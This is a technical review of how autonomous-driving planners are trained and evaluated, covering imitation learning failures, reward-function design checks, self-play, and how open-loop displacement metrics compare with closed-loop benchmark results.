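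Later theoretical results are mixed. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case DAgger can't improve on behaviour cloning. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some problems with continuous actions, such as steering angles, error can grow exponentially with the length of the drive, and that longer demonstrations don't help. An error of 1 cm that doubled every second would exceed 10 m after ten seconds. By contrast, Foster, Block and Misra question behaviour cloning's reputation for scaling badly in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They show that with a suitable loss and a limit on the total penalty, the amount of data it needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the drive. These results describe what can happen under stated conditions, so a developer can't use them to predict how often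 a particular planner will leave its lane.

### How ChauffeurNet filled the gap

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a planner at Waymo on about 60 days of continuous human driving, or some 30 million examples. The planner's input was a clean top-down drawing of the scene, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. When trained by imitation alone, it still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them on narrow streets where it could have edged past.

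The team then added synthetic driving errors to the recorded data. They moved a trajectory's midpoint by up to half a metre, turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from the original start, through the disturbed point, to the original end. This gave the planner examples of returning to its lane. Some of the altered trajectories hit other vehicles or left the road, and the team kept them so that training would include such cases. They added losses that penalised overlap with other road users and with anything off the road. For a random half of the examples, they also switched off the imitation loss, so that only the added losses counted.

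Bansal and colleagues compared versions of the planner in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. The version trained without altered trajectories never recovered from being placed off-centre before a bend, while the full version always did. With a parked car on the right, the full version hit it in 10% of runs, and the others hit it about half the time. The full version also drove a real car. These results are outdated as a measure of what planners can do, but many later planners combine imitation with added losses in the same way.

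With this method, a developer soon has to go beyond the recording. Nobody drove the altered trajectories, so the team had to decide how the car should respond to a drift. They chose a smooth return to the original path, which is sensible in an empty lane but could be wrong if a cyclist has moved up alongside. The losses for collisions and for leaving the road are also judgements about good driving, even if nobody would dispute them. The full version again raised a disputed judgement, which is how aggressively to pass. In two of the 20 tests behind a slow car, it tried to pass too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

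Current planners still fail in simple situations. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) replaced the planner in UniAD, a well-known end-to-end system, with each of 16 textbook planners that search for a path and check it for collisions. UniAD's own planner had learned from human recordings. The textbook planners all received the same information from UniAD's perception. In a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, nine of them scored higher than the learned planner and seven scored lower. The learned planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the best textbook planner.

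Across all scenarios, the learned planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of these the best textbook planner finished the route. Look concludes that the learned planner caused those 31 crashes, because a different planner with the same perception avoided them. The experiment doesn't show which weakness of imitation was responsible. It also doesn't show that learned planners are generally worse, since a newer one, WA-JEPA, scored higher than every textbook planner on the same scenarios.

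### Learning the wrong reason

A planner can copy a driver's actions accurately without learning what prompted them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera whose view includes the dashboard, where a warning light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The planner learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded driver's actions almost perfectly. When the planner drives the car itself, the light stays off until the planner brakes, so the light can't prompt it to brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered, the planner would have to learn to respond to the pedestrian instead.

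Extra information can make a planner drive worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained two versions of a planner in a video game, one with access to the car's recent path and one without. The version with access to the path predicted recorded driving better, but it covered about half the distance and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also had more collisions, but this is weaker evidence because the number varied so much between runs.

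Codevilla and colleagues found a similar fault, which they call the inertia problem, in simulated city driving. In recordings, a car that is stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next. Their planner learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and after stopping it sometimes never moved again. A larger share of test drives failed this way as training data increased, and in most conditions the planner did best with 10 hours of driving rather than 50 or 100. Adding a second task, predicting the car's speed from the camera image, reduced the problem but did not remove it. Bansal and colleagues had earlier found a related fault, in which a planner might stop at a stop sign only if it was already slowing down, so they hid the car's past motion in half the training examples.

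These are old models, but the problem remains. Guo and colleagues, in the robotics work on takeovers, call it a "standing hazard" of imitation learning and note that each new instance has needed its own fix. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in SparseDrive, a more recent end-to-end planner. The study removed one detected object at a time from the planner's internal description of the scene and measured how much the planned trajectory moved. It then compared this movement with a separate estimate of whether the object could physically affect the car, based on the object's distance, speed and type.

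On average, objects that could matter had 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as objects that couldn't. But in some frames, an irrelevant roadside object moved the plan as much as a hazard did. The audit is useful because it needs no retraining, but it depends on a judgement about which objects are relevant. It would probably count a parked ice-cream van well clear of the car's path as irrelevant, though a careful driver might still slow down in case a child runs out from behind it.

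### A driver who knew more

Recorded drivers may act on information that the planner never receives. A driver in a high seat might see 80 metres past a delivery van, enough to pass it safely, while the ego vehicle's sensors cover only 40. A planner that copies this driver learns to pull out with half the view that made the manoeuvre safe. Another driver might have noticed an oncoming motorist flash their headlights, or might know that the van's driver always takes ten minutes at that address. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) relays the general point that imitating a good demonstrator needn't produce good results when the demonstrator and learner receive different inputs.

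*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in the CARLA driving simulator. The demonstrator was a program given the exact position and speed of everything in the scene, including objects hidden from the car's cameras. It could brake for a pedestrian the planner couldn't see, or drive through a gap with a tiny margin because it had the other cars' exact speeds.

Nguyen and colleagues made the program ignore road users outside the cameras' view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning across it. They then trained the same planner on the same amount of data from the changed program. The planner's driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on routes of about 2 km, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 m. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, which multiplies penalties together, so a long route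 has more chances to lose points. The program's own score didn't change, so the planner improved even though the driver it copied was no better.

Developers can rewrite a driving program to ignore what the planner can't see, but they can't change what information a human driver used in an existing recording. They can instead add sensors, accept the mismatch, or discard recordings where the driver seems to have relied on something the planner can't see. Such recordings are hard to find because the missing information isn't in the data. In 2026, Guan and colleagues still listed the mismatch between learner and expert as an open problem in the field.

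### When drivers break the rules, or passengers want something else

Even a competent driver with the right information may want something the developer doesn't. Many drivers roll through a stop sign when a junction looks empty, and a planner that copied them would do so too. US regulators dealt with this behaviour in an automated system in early 2022, when Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because a test version of its Full Self-Driving software could cross all-way-stop junctions at up to 5.6 mph without stopping.

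According to recall report 22V-037, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, the owner had to switch the feature on. It worked only when the car detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, had a good enough view, and found speed limits of 30 mph or less on every road meeting there. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the feature and disabled it through a software update. The recall shows that a regulator may refuse to accept a common human habit in an automated car, even when the developer has limited it to quiet junctions. It isn't evidence that imitation learning produces rolling stops, because the explicit conditions suggest that engineers designed the feature. A developer who relies on recordings would still have to remove or correct such stops. Human drivers also fail some of the other written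 checks that planning benchmarks apply.

Passengers may also not want a car that drives as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues had people drive in a simulator and later ride in simulated automated cars with different driving styles, including their own. People tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They also preferred the style they believed was their own, but they often drove more aggressively than they believed. Preferences also varied with the traffic situation.

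The study was small and took place in a simulator, where participants had no real time pressure, so it doesn't show how much more cautious a real car should be. But it weakens the argument that recorded driving must reflect what people want because they chose it freely, since the same person can want different driving as a passenger than as a driver.

### Inferring what the driver wanted

If copying actions is unreliable, a developer could try to infer the driver's objective and design the planner to optimise it. This is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be optimal. A planner with the right reward function could handle situations that no recording covers, because it would select actions by how well they meet the driver's objective.

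Many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell showed in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that a reward of zero for everything always fits, since every action is then equally good. Doubling all the rewards also leaves the best actions unchanged. The developer therefore has to supply a principle for choosing among these functions, such as a preference for those that make the recorded behaviour clearly better than the alternatives.

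The delivery van example shows that the problem remains even with sensible reward functions. With the original invented numbers, passing has an expected cost of 100 units and the van will leave after 60 seconds. If a recorded driver waits, the driver's cost of delay must be below 100 ÷ 60, or about 1.67 units per second. Values of 0.5 and 1.5 both fit, but they lead to different choices if the van will stay for 120 seconds. A planner using 0.5 would wait, because waiting would cost 60 units, while a planner using 1.5 would pass, because waiting would cost 180.

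Further recordings can narrow the range. If the same driver passes a van that will stay for 120 seconds, the cost of delay must be above 0.83 units per second. But this assumes that the driver judged the risk correctly. A driver whose delay costs 2 units per second would also wait for 60 seconds if they believed the risk was twice as high as it is, since passing would then seem to cost 200 units and waiting only 120. The developer can't tell from the recordings whether a driver is impatient and overestimates the risk or is patient and estimates it well, and a planner should copy only one of these drivers. Different drivers will also have different costs of delay, and even if the developer inferred each one accurately, they would still have to choose which to use.

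### The case for human data

Supporters of imitation learning can accept most of these objections and still argue that human driving is the best training target available. No rulebook specifies how far to creep out at a blind junction, how much room to leave a nervous cyclist or how long to wait before assuming that another driver is giving way. Large recordings contain many examples of each from many drivers, so the habits of any one careless driver matter less, and developers can remove speeding, rolling stops and near misses. Copying common practice also makes a car easier for other people to predict.

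The benchmark results give this view some support. In the nuPlan scores that Look collected, Diffusion Planner, which learned from human recordings, scored 82.8 on the mostly ordinary Val14 scenes with reactive traffic. Adding a rule-based step to refine its output raised the score to 92.9, the highest in the comparison. A planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 90.6, so human recordings aren't essential for a high score. But the benchmark mainly checks things that people have written down, and its scores may barely reflect the unwritten courtesies that recordings are supposed to teach. Zou and colleagues also built on human data. They started with a planner already trained by imitation, then used reinforcement learning to improve the candidates for which the recordings gave no guidance.

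Filtering can also bias the data. Bansal and colleagues removed long stretches in which the car stood still, a reasonable way to avoid filling the data with waits at red lights. The same filter could remove drivers who waited behind a van and keep those who passed it, which would make passing look more common than it is. A filter that removes illegal driving would keep both waiting and passing wherever both are legal.

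If 70% of the remaining drivers pass within 30 seconds, a planner can learn that the driver behind probably expects it to pass. But the figure doesn't show that passing was worth the risk, and the 30% who waited may have been the better drivers.

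## Reward functions in place of recorded driving

A developer who doubts that recorded drivers weighed risk against delay correctly can set the trade-off directly by writing a reward function. The developer then doesn't have to specify the right manoeuvre for each scene, but still has to decide how much delay to accept to avoid a given risk of a crash, and that decision applies to every scene.

### How training by reward works

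Reinforcement learning makes a planner more likely to repeat choices that led to better scores than usual. The training program adds up the rewards from a simulated drive and compares the total with what the planner usually achieves in that situation. The planner's choices are partly random so that it tries different manoeuvres.

Many recent planners use a version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The planner proposes several trajectories for the same scene, and the program works out an advantage A for each one from its reward R:

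Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four trajectories past a cardboard box score 8, 8, 6 and 2. The average is 6, so training makes the first two more likely and the last one less likely, and neither encourages nor discourages the third. If the first two pass the box on opposite sides, training by reward handles the tie well because it encourages both equally, whereas squared error favours a path between them.

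However, Yang, Wang and colleagues point out in their survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), that a planner learns little from a group of trajectories with similar scores. Scores are often similar because the scene is routine, or because a planner trained by imitation tends to propose slight variations on one manoeuvre. To learn whether to pass a parked van, the planner has to propose both waiting and passing, and the reward function has to score them differently. The weights in the reward function then determine which one the planner learns.

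### Eight checks for a reward function

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the researchers to fill gaps in the published descriptions. They proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

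| Check | What to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward encourage a way of driving instead of a result? | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| Preference order | Does it rank two drives as people would? | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | How much successful driving makes up for one crash? | Five junction crossings make up for a crash |
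| Loopholes | Can the planner earn reward by behaving badly? | Driving in circles earns reward for progress |
| Missing attributes | Does it leave out something that matters? | Without a comfort term, harsh acceleration costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same result twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repairs both count damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust it until the planner drove well? | The weights may suit only the conditions used for tuning |
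| Incomplete description | Does the publication leave out part of the problem? | The time limit is missing |

At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that usually helps, such as staying in the centre of the lane. Two of them penalised any overlap with the opposite lane, which would discourage a car from passing the van even on an empty road. All eight research groups that described how they designed their rewards had used trial and error.

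For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could do this for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crashing car the higher score. The reward published with the CARLA simulator gave about one point per metre of progress, so driving 500 m and then crashing earned about 501 points, while staying parked earned none.

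A planner trained with this reward wouldn't necessarily learn to crash, because completing the 1 km trip earned about 1,003 points. The flaw matters when a safe trip isn't possible, or when the developer has to decide whether a risky planner is better than none.

### How much progress is worth one crash?

The third check is to calculate how often a planner could crash and still score as well as a car that never moves. It works even for a reward that ranks a crash below staying parked. A suitable example is the reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for a car crossing a junction. It subtracts 0.01 points for every 0.2-second step and 10 points for a collision, and adds 1 point for reaching the other side.

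Knox and colleagues assumed that a successful crossing covers about 20 m in 4 seconds, and that an attempt ends after 20 seconds. The totals are then:

- Successful crossing: 1 − (20 × 0.01) = 0.8
- Crash halfway: −10 − (10 × 0.01) = −10.1
- Staying put: −(100 × 0.01) = −1

If p is the share of attempts that succeed, driving and staying put score equally when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

This gives p = 9.1 ÷ 10.9, or about 0.835. A planner could crash once for every five successful crossings and score about as well as a car that stayed put. Including the half-crossing driven before each crash, that is one collision every 0.11 km.

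None of the nine reward functions set a higher safety standard than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States, though they said that one of the nine, written for a racing game, should not be judged by real-world standards. The strictest had a break-even point of about 1 km per collision. They calculated that this was 2,000 times the drunk teenager's crash rate, which puts the teenager at roughly 2,000 km per collision. To meet even that standard, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 points instead of 10. The gap is so large that the exact length of a crossing hardly matters.

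A small crash penalty is practical early in training, because the planner crashes often and a heavy penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a planner that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. Both methods require the developer to know that value.

Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every term in money, so that developers can add the terms without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Other terms are harder to price. For example, a reward based on distance covered would rate a taxi that always stops halfway as highly as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. The researchers would prefer the second taxi for their own commutes, but how much a passenger loses by being left halfway depends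 on why they are travelling.

### Checking rewards since then

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner found no comprehensive framework for validating reward functions apart from Knox and colleagues' manual checks. They consider some of these checks impractical to do by hand for a task as complex as driving, and call for an automatic method. As a first step, they suggest programs that generate dangerous scenes. Such programs could expose a reward function that encourages crashes, but someone would still have to decide which of two safe drives should score higher.

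Most of the rewards they reviewed add up terms for safety, progress and other aims, and several have no comfort term. They also warn that a car behind a stationary obstacle might crash into it, because the penalties for waiting eventually exceed the penalty for a collision. The junction reward deducts 0.05 points per second. Without a time limit, a car would lose as many points by waiting 200 seconds as by crashing, and a delivery van can easily stop for longer.

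Two years later, Yang and colleagues still find that developers usually tune the weights by hand and don't always report how they combine the terms. A planner can also raise its total score by exploiting an easy component without driving better overall. The researchers recommend examining each component separately, which would at least show whether a higher score came from safer driving or faster progress.

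### Where the standard of good driving comes from

The most cautious alternative to pure imitation still trains on recorded driving but adds rewards for a few undisputed goals. Waymo's *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) combines imitation with a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The reward helps most in difficult scenes, where the recordings give the least guidance. Human driving is still the standard for everything else, including how long to wait behind a van.

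Another approach, called distillation, trains the planner (the student) to reproduce the scores given by a program (the teacher) that has more information. In *Hydra-MDP* (2024), the teacher scores a fixed list of possible trajectories by applying written checks, using the true positions of other road users. The planner learns to predict those scores from its own sensor data. It also learns from the human trajectory, so its standard comes partly from the recorded driver and partly from whoever wrote the checks.

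*ZTRS* (2025) removes imitation and trains the planner only on such scores. The planner doesn't pick up human drivers' bad habits, but it also has no human example to follow when the checks don't favour one option. If waiting and passing receive the same score, training doesn't teach the planner to prefer either, even if most people would strongly prefer one.

In self-play, one planner controls many or all of the cars in a simulation, so the ego vehicle learns among copies of itself. The reward specifies what each car should achieve, so nobody has to demonstrate good driving. During training, the cars develop conventions for interacting, such as which car goes first at a narrow gap. The standard for good driving therefore depends on both the reward and the behaviour of the simulated traffic.

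Self-play needs a great deal of simulated driving. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) reports that the GigaFlow system covered 1.6 billion km in ten days of training. PufferDrive, a simulator for this kind of training, runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan.

GigaFlow also varies the reward during training. Distelzweig and colleagues used the same technique in PufferDrive, giving each car a random set of ten reward weights in each episode and providing them to the planner as input. After training, they could make the same planner drive aggressively, normally or cautiously by changing the weights. The aggressive version collided most often, while the other two had equally low collision rates. The normal version was the most comfortable, because the cautious one kept adjusting its speed to preserve a large gap. A developer using this technique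 can choose the weights after training, but must still choose them before the car carries passengers.

Evidence is mixed on whether self-play improves on training a single car. *DriveZero* (2026) let one planner control the ego vehicle and up to ten others, and found no consistent advantage over training the ego vehicle alone, even with twice as many training updates. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports gains of 3.1 points over single-car training and 14.6 points over behaviour cloning on HUGSIM, a closed-loop benchmark. In one example, only the self-play planner had learned to brake for a slowing car.

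### Self-play planners among unfamiliar drivers

A planner that learns among copies of itself might drive well only with those copies. Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench to test this. It connects PufferDrive to nuPlan and adds two sets of 1,000 scenes from Waymo's recordings, one chosen at random and the other for difficult interactions. The surrounding traffic can behave in eight ways. It can follow simple rules, replay recorded movements or use one of several learned driving styles.

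The table gives overall scores out of 100. The last three columns all use the interactive scenes, but with different traffic.

| Planner | Val14 | interPlan | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.13 | 41.68 | 29.23 | 24.11 | 20.68 |
| Self-play | 67.24 | 42.10 | 59.45 | 45.08 | 37.07 |
| Combination of both | 92.49 | 43.24 | 73.98 | 57.10 | 52.37 |

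On the mostly routine Val14 scenes, the self-play planner scored far below PDM-Closed, the simple rule-based planner described earlier. It made slightly more progress but did worse on collisions, on keeping a safe time gap and on comfort, where it scored 39 against PDM-Closed's 95. The self-play planner's reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road, so Knox and colleagues' check for missing attributes would predict the low comfort score.

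On interPlan, the two planners had almost equal total scores, although they drove very differently. The self-play planner scored 70 for progress along the route and 11 for comfort, while PDM-Closed scored 45 and 94. A modest change in the weights used to calculate the total could put either planner ahead.

The self-play planner's score also fell when it drove among rule-based or recorded cars instead of copies of itself. Part of the drop may be due to harder traffic, because PDM-Closed also scored lower among those cars. The collision results are clearer. In the interactive scenes, the self-play planner caused almost no collisions among copies of itself, but its collision rate was about ten times as high among rule-based cars. This gap remained throughout 100 billion steps of training, and a more detailed reward did not close it.

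One reason may be that copies of the same planner, meeting at the narrow gap between parked cars, can settle on a shared habit about who goes first and then never practise with a driver who has a different habit. Distelzweig and colleagues say GigaFlow's varied rewards produce more robust planners because the cars meet a wider range of behaviour in training. Their results show a weakness of self-play with one fixed reward, but they did not run GigaFlow itself.

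Their remedy is the combined planner in the table. It uses PDM-Closed until every trajectory that PDM-Closed proposes scores zero, then chooses among the self-play planner's best actions. It had the highest score in all five columns. However, it chooses among those actions using BehaviorBench's own scoring formula, which gives it an advantage over the other planners in the last three columns. The formula's weights are also disputable. For drives that reach the goal without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, 50% of the score depends on staying aligned with the lane, 30% on staying centred and only 20% on comfort.

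### Training on the measure used for grading

Waymo's 2025 challenge for end-to-end planners used rare and difficult scenes, and graded each planned trajectory by how closely it matched trajectories that human raters had scored out of 10. Poutine scored 7.986 and AutoVLA 7.556. Both planners build on the same family of vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, and both used GRPO for their final stage of training.

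Poutine's reward was the challenge's rater-based score, whereas AutoVLA's was displacement error. AutoVLA's reinforcement learning therefore still treated the recorded trajectory as the right answer. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), who introduced the dataset in *WOD-E2E*, report that reinforcement learning improved both planners but helped Poutine considerably more, which they attribute mainly to the choice of reward.

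The planners also differed in their training data, so their results don't by themselves show that human ratings make a better target than recordings. Poutine trained on Waymo's scenes and on CoVLA, a set of Japanese driving videos, while AutoVLA combined Waymo's scenes with nuPlan and nuScenes. They also learned from different written explanations of driving decisions. AutoVLA used reinforcement learning partly to reduce unnecessary reasoning in simple scenes (Zhou, 2025).

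The reward seems to explain only a small part of Poutine's lead over AutoVLA. In *Poutine* (2025), Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues report a test score of 7.91 before reinforcement learning and 7.99 after it. The rater-based reward therefore added about 0.08 points, but Poutine finished 0.43 ahead. If reinforcement learning also improved AutoVLA, Poutine must have led by at least 0.35 points before that stage.

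Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) later came closer to a fair test in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They retrained AutoVLA and several other planners on Waymo's scenes alone and gave them all a reward based on the rater scores. On 100 scenes kept out of this final stage, AutoVLA improved by 0.043 points, from 6.744 to 6.787. These scores aren't directly comparable with the challenge results, because the training data and test scenes differ. But the small gain shows that switching to a rater-based reward doesn't guarantee a large improvement.

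Lu and colleagues' own planner, DIAL, improved by 0.515 points on the same scenes. It considers eight kinds of manoeuvre in every scene, including turning, changing lanes and slowing down, so the raters' scores can distinguish between options that really differ. This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' point about groups of similar trajectories.

Poutine was also graded by the measure it had trained on. This wasn't cheating, since its training used 479 rated scenes that were separate from the test set. But a planner can learn to satisfy a scoring formula without driving better, and new scenes won't reveal this if the formula stays the same. Lu and colleagues identify two ways it could happen with the rater-based score:

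- The formula checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the trajectory can wander in between.
- The formula takes the best match among up to three rated trajectories, so the planner can aim for whichever highly rated one is easiest to match.

They therefore changed the training reward so that it checks the position every second and combines the rated trajectories using weights that the planner can't influence. They kept the standard formula for the final grading. They don't claim that Poutine exploited either weakness, and Poutine gained so little from reinforcement learning that doing so could have raised its score only slightly.

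Their results also show why developers need to test planners on unseen scenes. Curious-VLA, another of the retrained planners, gained an average of 1.33 points across all 438 scenes, but 338 of those scenes had been used for reinforcement learning. On the 100 unseen scenes, it gained only 0.146 points.

Testing on unseen scenes can show that a planner has adapted too closely to its training scenes, but detecting adaptation to a scoring formula takes a different measure. Developers need one because they now often use benchmark scores directly as rewards. In results that Yang and colleagues collected, the planner EvaDrive scored 94.9 on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark with a rule-based score, and AutoVLA scored 89.1. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA where a planner's driving affects what it encounters next, AutoVLA scored higher, at 78.84 to EvaDrive's 64.96. The two benchmarks differ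 in their scenes and simulators as well as their formulas, so the reversal doesn't prove that either planner exploited a score. But a developer who compared only the NAVSIM scores would have picked the planner that did worse on Bench2Drive.

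## Scoring a planner by its distance from the recorded trajectory

Unlike most of the reward functions and benchmark scores described so far, an older way of grading a planner needs no hand-chosen weights. It measures only how far the planned trajectory lies from the recorded one, so a planner can get a perfect score only by doing exactly what the recorded driver did.

### ADE, FDE and L2 error

Suppose the planner outputs T positions, p₁ to p_T, and the recorded driver was at g₁ to g_T at the same moments. The average and final displacement errors are

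ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖pₜ − gₜ‖

FDE = ‖p_T − g_T‖

where ‖ ‖ means the straight-line distance in metres. L2 error is another name for this distance. Researchers often report it on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. They usually give the error at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, followed by the average of the three.

Papers calculate this distance in different ways. *MomADv2* (2026) takes the distance at exactly 1, 2 and 3 seconds, while Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, average all the distances up to each of those times. If a plan's error starts at zero and grows by 0.1 m every half second, the mean of the three values is 0.40 m by the first method and 0.25 m by the second.

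In the delivery van example, the measure can score a crash better than a safe stop. Suppose the van is 2 m wide and the car 1.8 m, so their centres must be at least 1.9 m apart sideways as the car passes. The recorded driver passes at 2.4 m. One planner copies this manoeuvre but moves out only 1.7 m and hits the van. Another brakes gently and stops several metres behind the van. The table gives the car's position at each second, in metres forward and metres sideways.

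| Trajectory | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | ADE | FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver | 6, 0.8 | 12, 2.4 | 18, 2.4 | – | – |
| Passes and hits the van | 6, 0.6 | 12, 1.7 | 18, 1.7 | 0.53 m | 0.70 m |
| Stops behind the van | 5, 0 | 8, 0 | 9, 0 | 5.09 m | 9.31 m |

The plan that hits the van has about a tenth of the average error of the plan that stops safely.

Researchers still commonly score planners by distance. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, lists recent planners whose average L2 errors on nuScenes range from 0.28 to 0.61 m, with several errors only a centimetre or two apart. Some researchers now report distance alongside closed-loop results, as *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) does with ADE over 2.5, 5.0 and 6.4 seconds.

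### Planning without seeing the road

Zhai and colleagues tested how much a planner needs to know about the road to score well on nuScenes. They trained a small neural network that received no camera images or laser scans. When they gave it only the car's recent path, its average L2 error was 0.97 m. Adding acceleration reduced this to 0.49 m, and adding speed reduced it to 0.35 m.

Giving the planner a command to turn left, turn right or go straight reduced its error to 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, an end-to-end planner that used cameras. But the researchers derived the command from the recorded future. Following common practice, they set it to "left" or "right" if the driver moved more than 2 m to that side in the next three seconds. In the van example, the command would have revealed that the driver was about to pull out.

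The network's collision rate was 0.19%, compared with 0.14% for VAD, a difference of two or three cases among 4,819. Zhai and colleagues called their network an "impractical toy" and presented it as evidence against the test.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, objected that the recent path came from the human driver and might therefore reveal part of the trajectory the planner was meant to predict. They removed it, kept the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and command, and called this version Ego-MLP. They scored it and other planners with the same program, and also measured how often each planner's plans crossed the edge of the road.

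| Planner | Uses cameras | Planner module receives the car's own motion | Average L2 error | Plans crossing the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 8.62% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 2.93% |

Ego-MLP had the lowest error in this comparison, but it crossed the road edge nearly twice as often as the better version of UniAD. The road-edge figures are approximate, because cars can legitimately drive over some of the boundaries marked in nuScenes. Continuing straight at the current speed produced a lower error than either camera-based planner did when it had no information about the car's motion.

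Speed matters so much because a small error in it produces a position error that grows over time. A planner that misjudges the car's speed by 0.5 m/s will be 0.5 m out after one second and 1.5 m out after three, for an average of 1 m. That is about as large as UniAD's entire error when it has no motion information. A planner that reads the speed directly avoids this error, even if it has no information about the road.

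When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its perception failed completely but its plans became only slightly less accurate. When they set its speed input to 100 m/s, the plans became wildly impractical.

These results provide little evidence about disputed manoeuvres. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data consists of driving straight ahead, where continuing as before is usually correct. The test failed on this data because the right answer was too easy to guess. A better dataset would make guessing harder, but it would not resolve the van example.

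Look found the same advantage in 2026. One of the textbook planners had an L2 error of 0.735 m on nuScenes, against 0.947 m for UniAD's learned planner, partly because it started from the car's measured speed and acceleration. The textbook planner that drove best in the closed-loop simulator had a larger error than the first textbook planner, at 0.871 m.

### Opposite rankings on nuPlan

The nuPlan benchmark allows a more direct comparison because it can test the same planner in open and closed loop. Its open-loop score combines position and heading errors over eight seconds into a number from 0 to 100, with higher scores for plans closer to the recording. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared this score with the closed-loop scores on Val14.

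| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score, reactive traffic | Closed-loop score, replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 54 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | 83 | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 50 | 53 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 72 | 73 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 92 | 93 |
| IDM | 38 | 77 | 76 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 92 | 93 |
| Recorded human trajectory | 100 | 80 | 94 |

PDM-Open had the highest open-loop score of any planner, although it received only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other road users. IDM, a simple rule for following the car in front, had the lowest open-loop score but drove better than any of the purely learned planners.

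For the first six planners in the table, the rank correlation between the open-loop score and the reactive closed-loop score is about −0.77, where 1 means the two scores rank the planners in the same order and −1 means the reverse order. Six planners are a small sample, but Dauner and colleagues also changed individual planners and saw the two scores move in opposite directions. When they cut IDM's maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s², its open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while its reactive score fell from 77 to 54.

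PDM-Hybrid is even clearer evidence that a planner's open-loop score can improve without its driving improving. It adds a learned correction to PDM-Closed's plans, but only after the first two seconds, which are the only part the simulator's controller uses. The correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84, but the car drove exactly as before. Correcting the first two seconds as well raised the open-loop score to 87 but lowered the reactive score to 58. An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged the open-loop score with the two closed-loop scores.

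One scene shows how open-loop and closed-loop scores can rank planners in opposite orders. IDM got a low open-loop score because it chose a different lane from the human driver, but a high closed-loop score because it stayed safely on the road. PDM-Open chose the human's lane, but its small errors accumulated in simulation until the car left the road.

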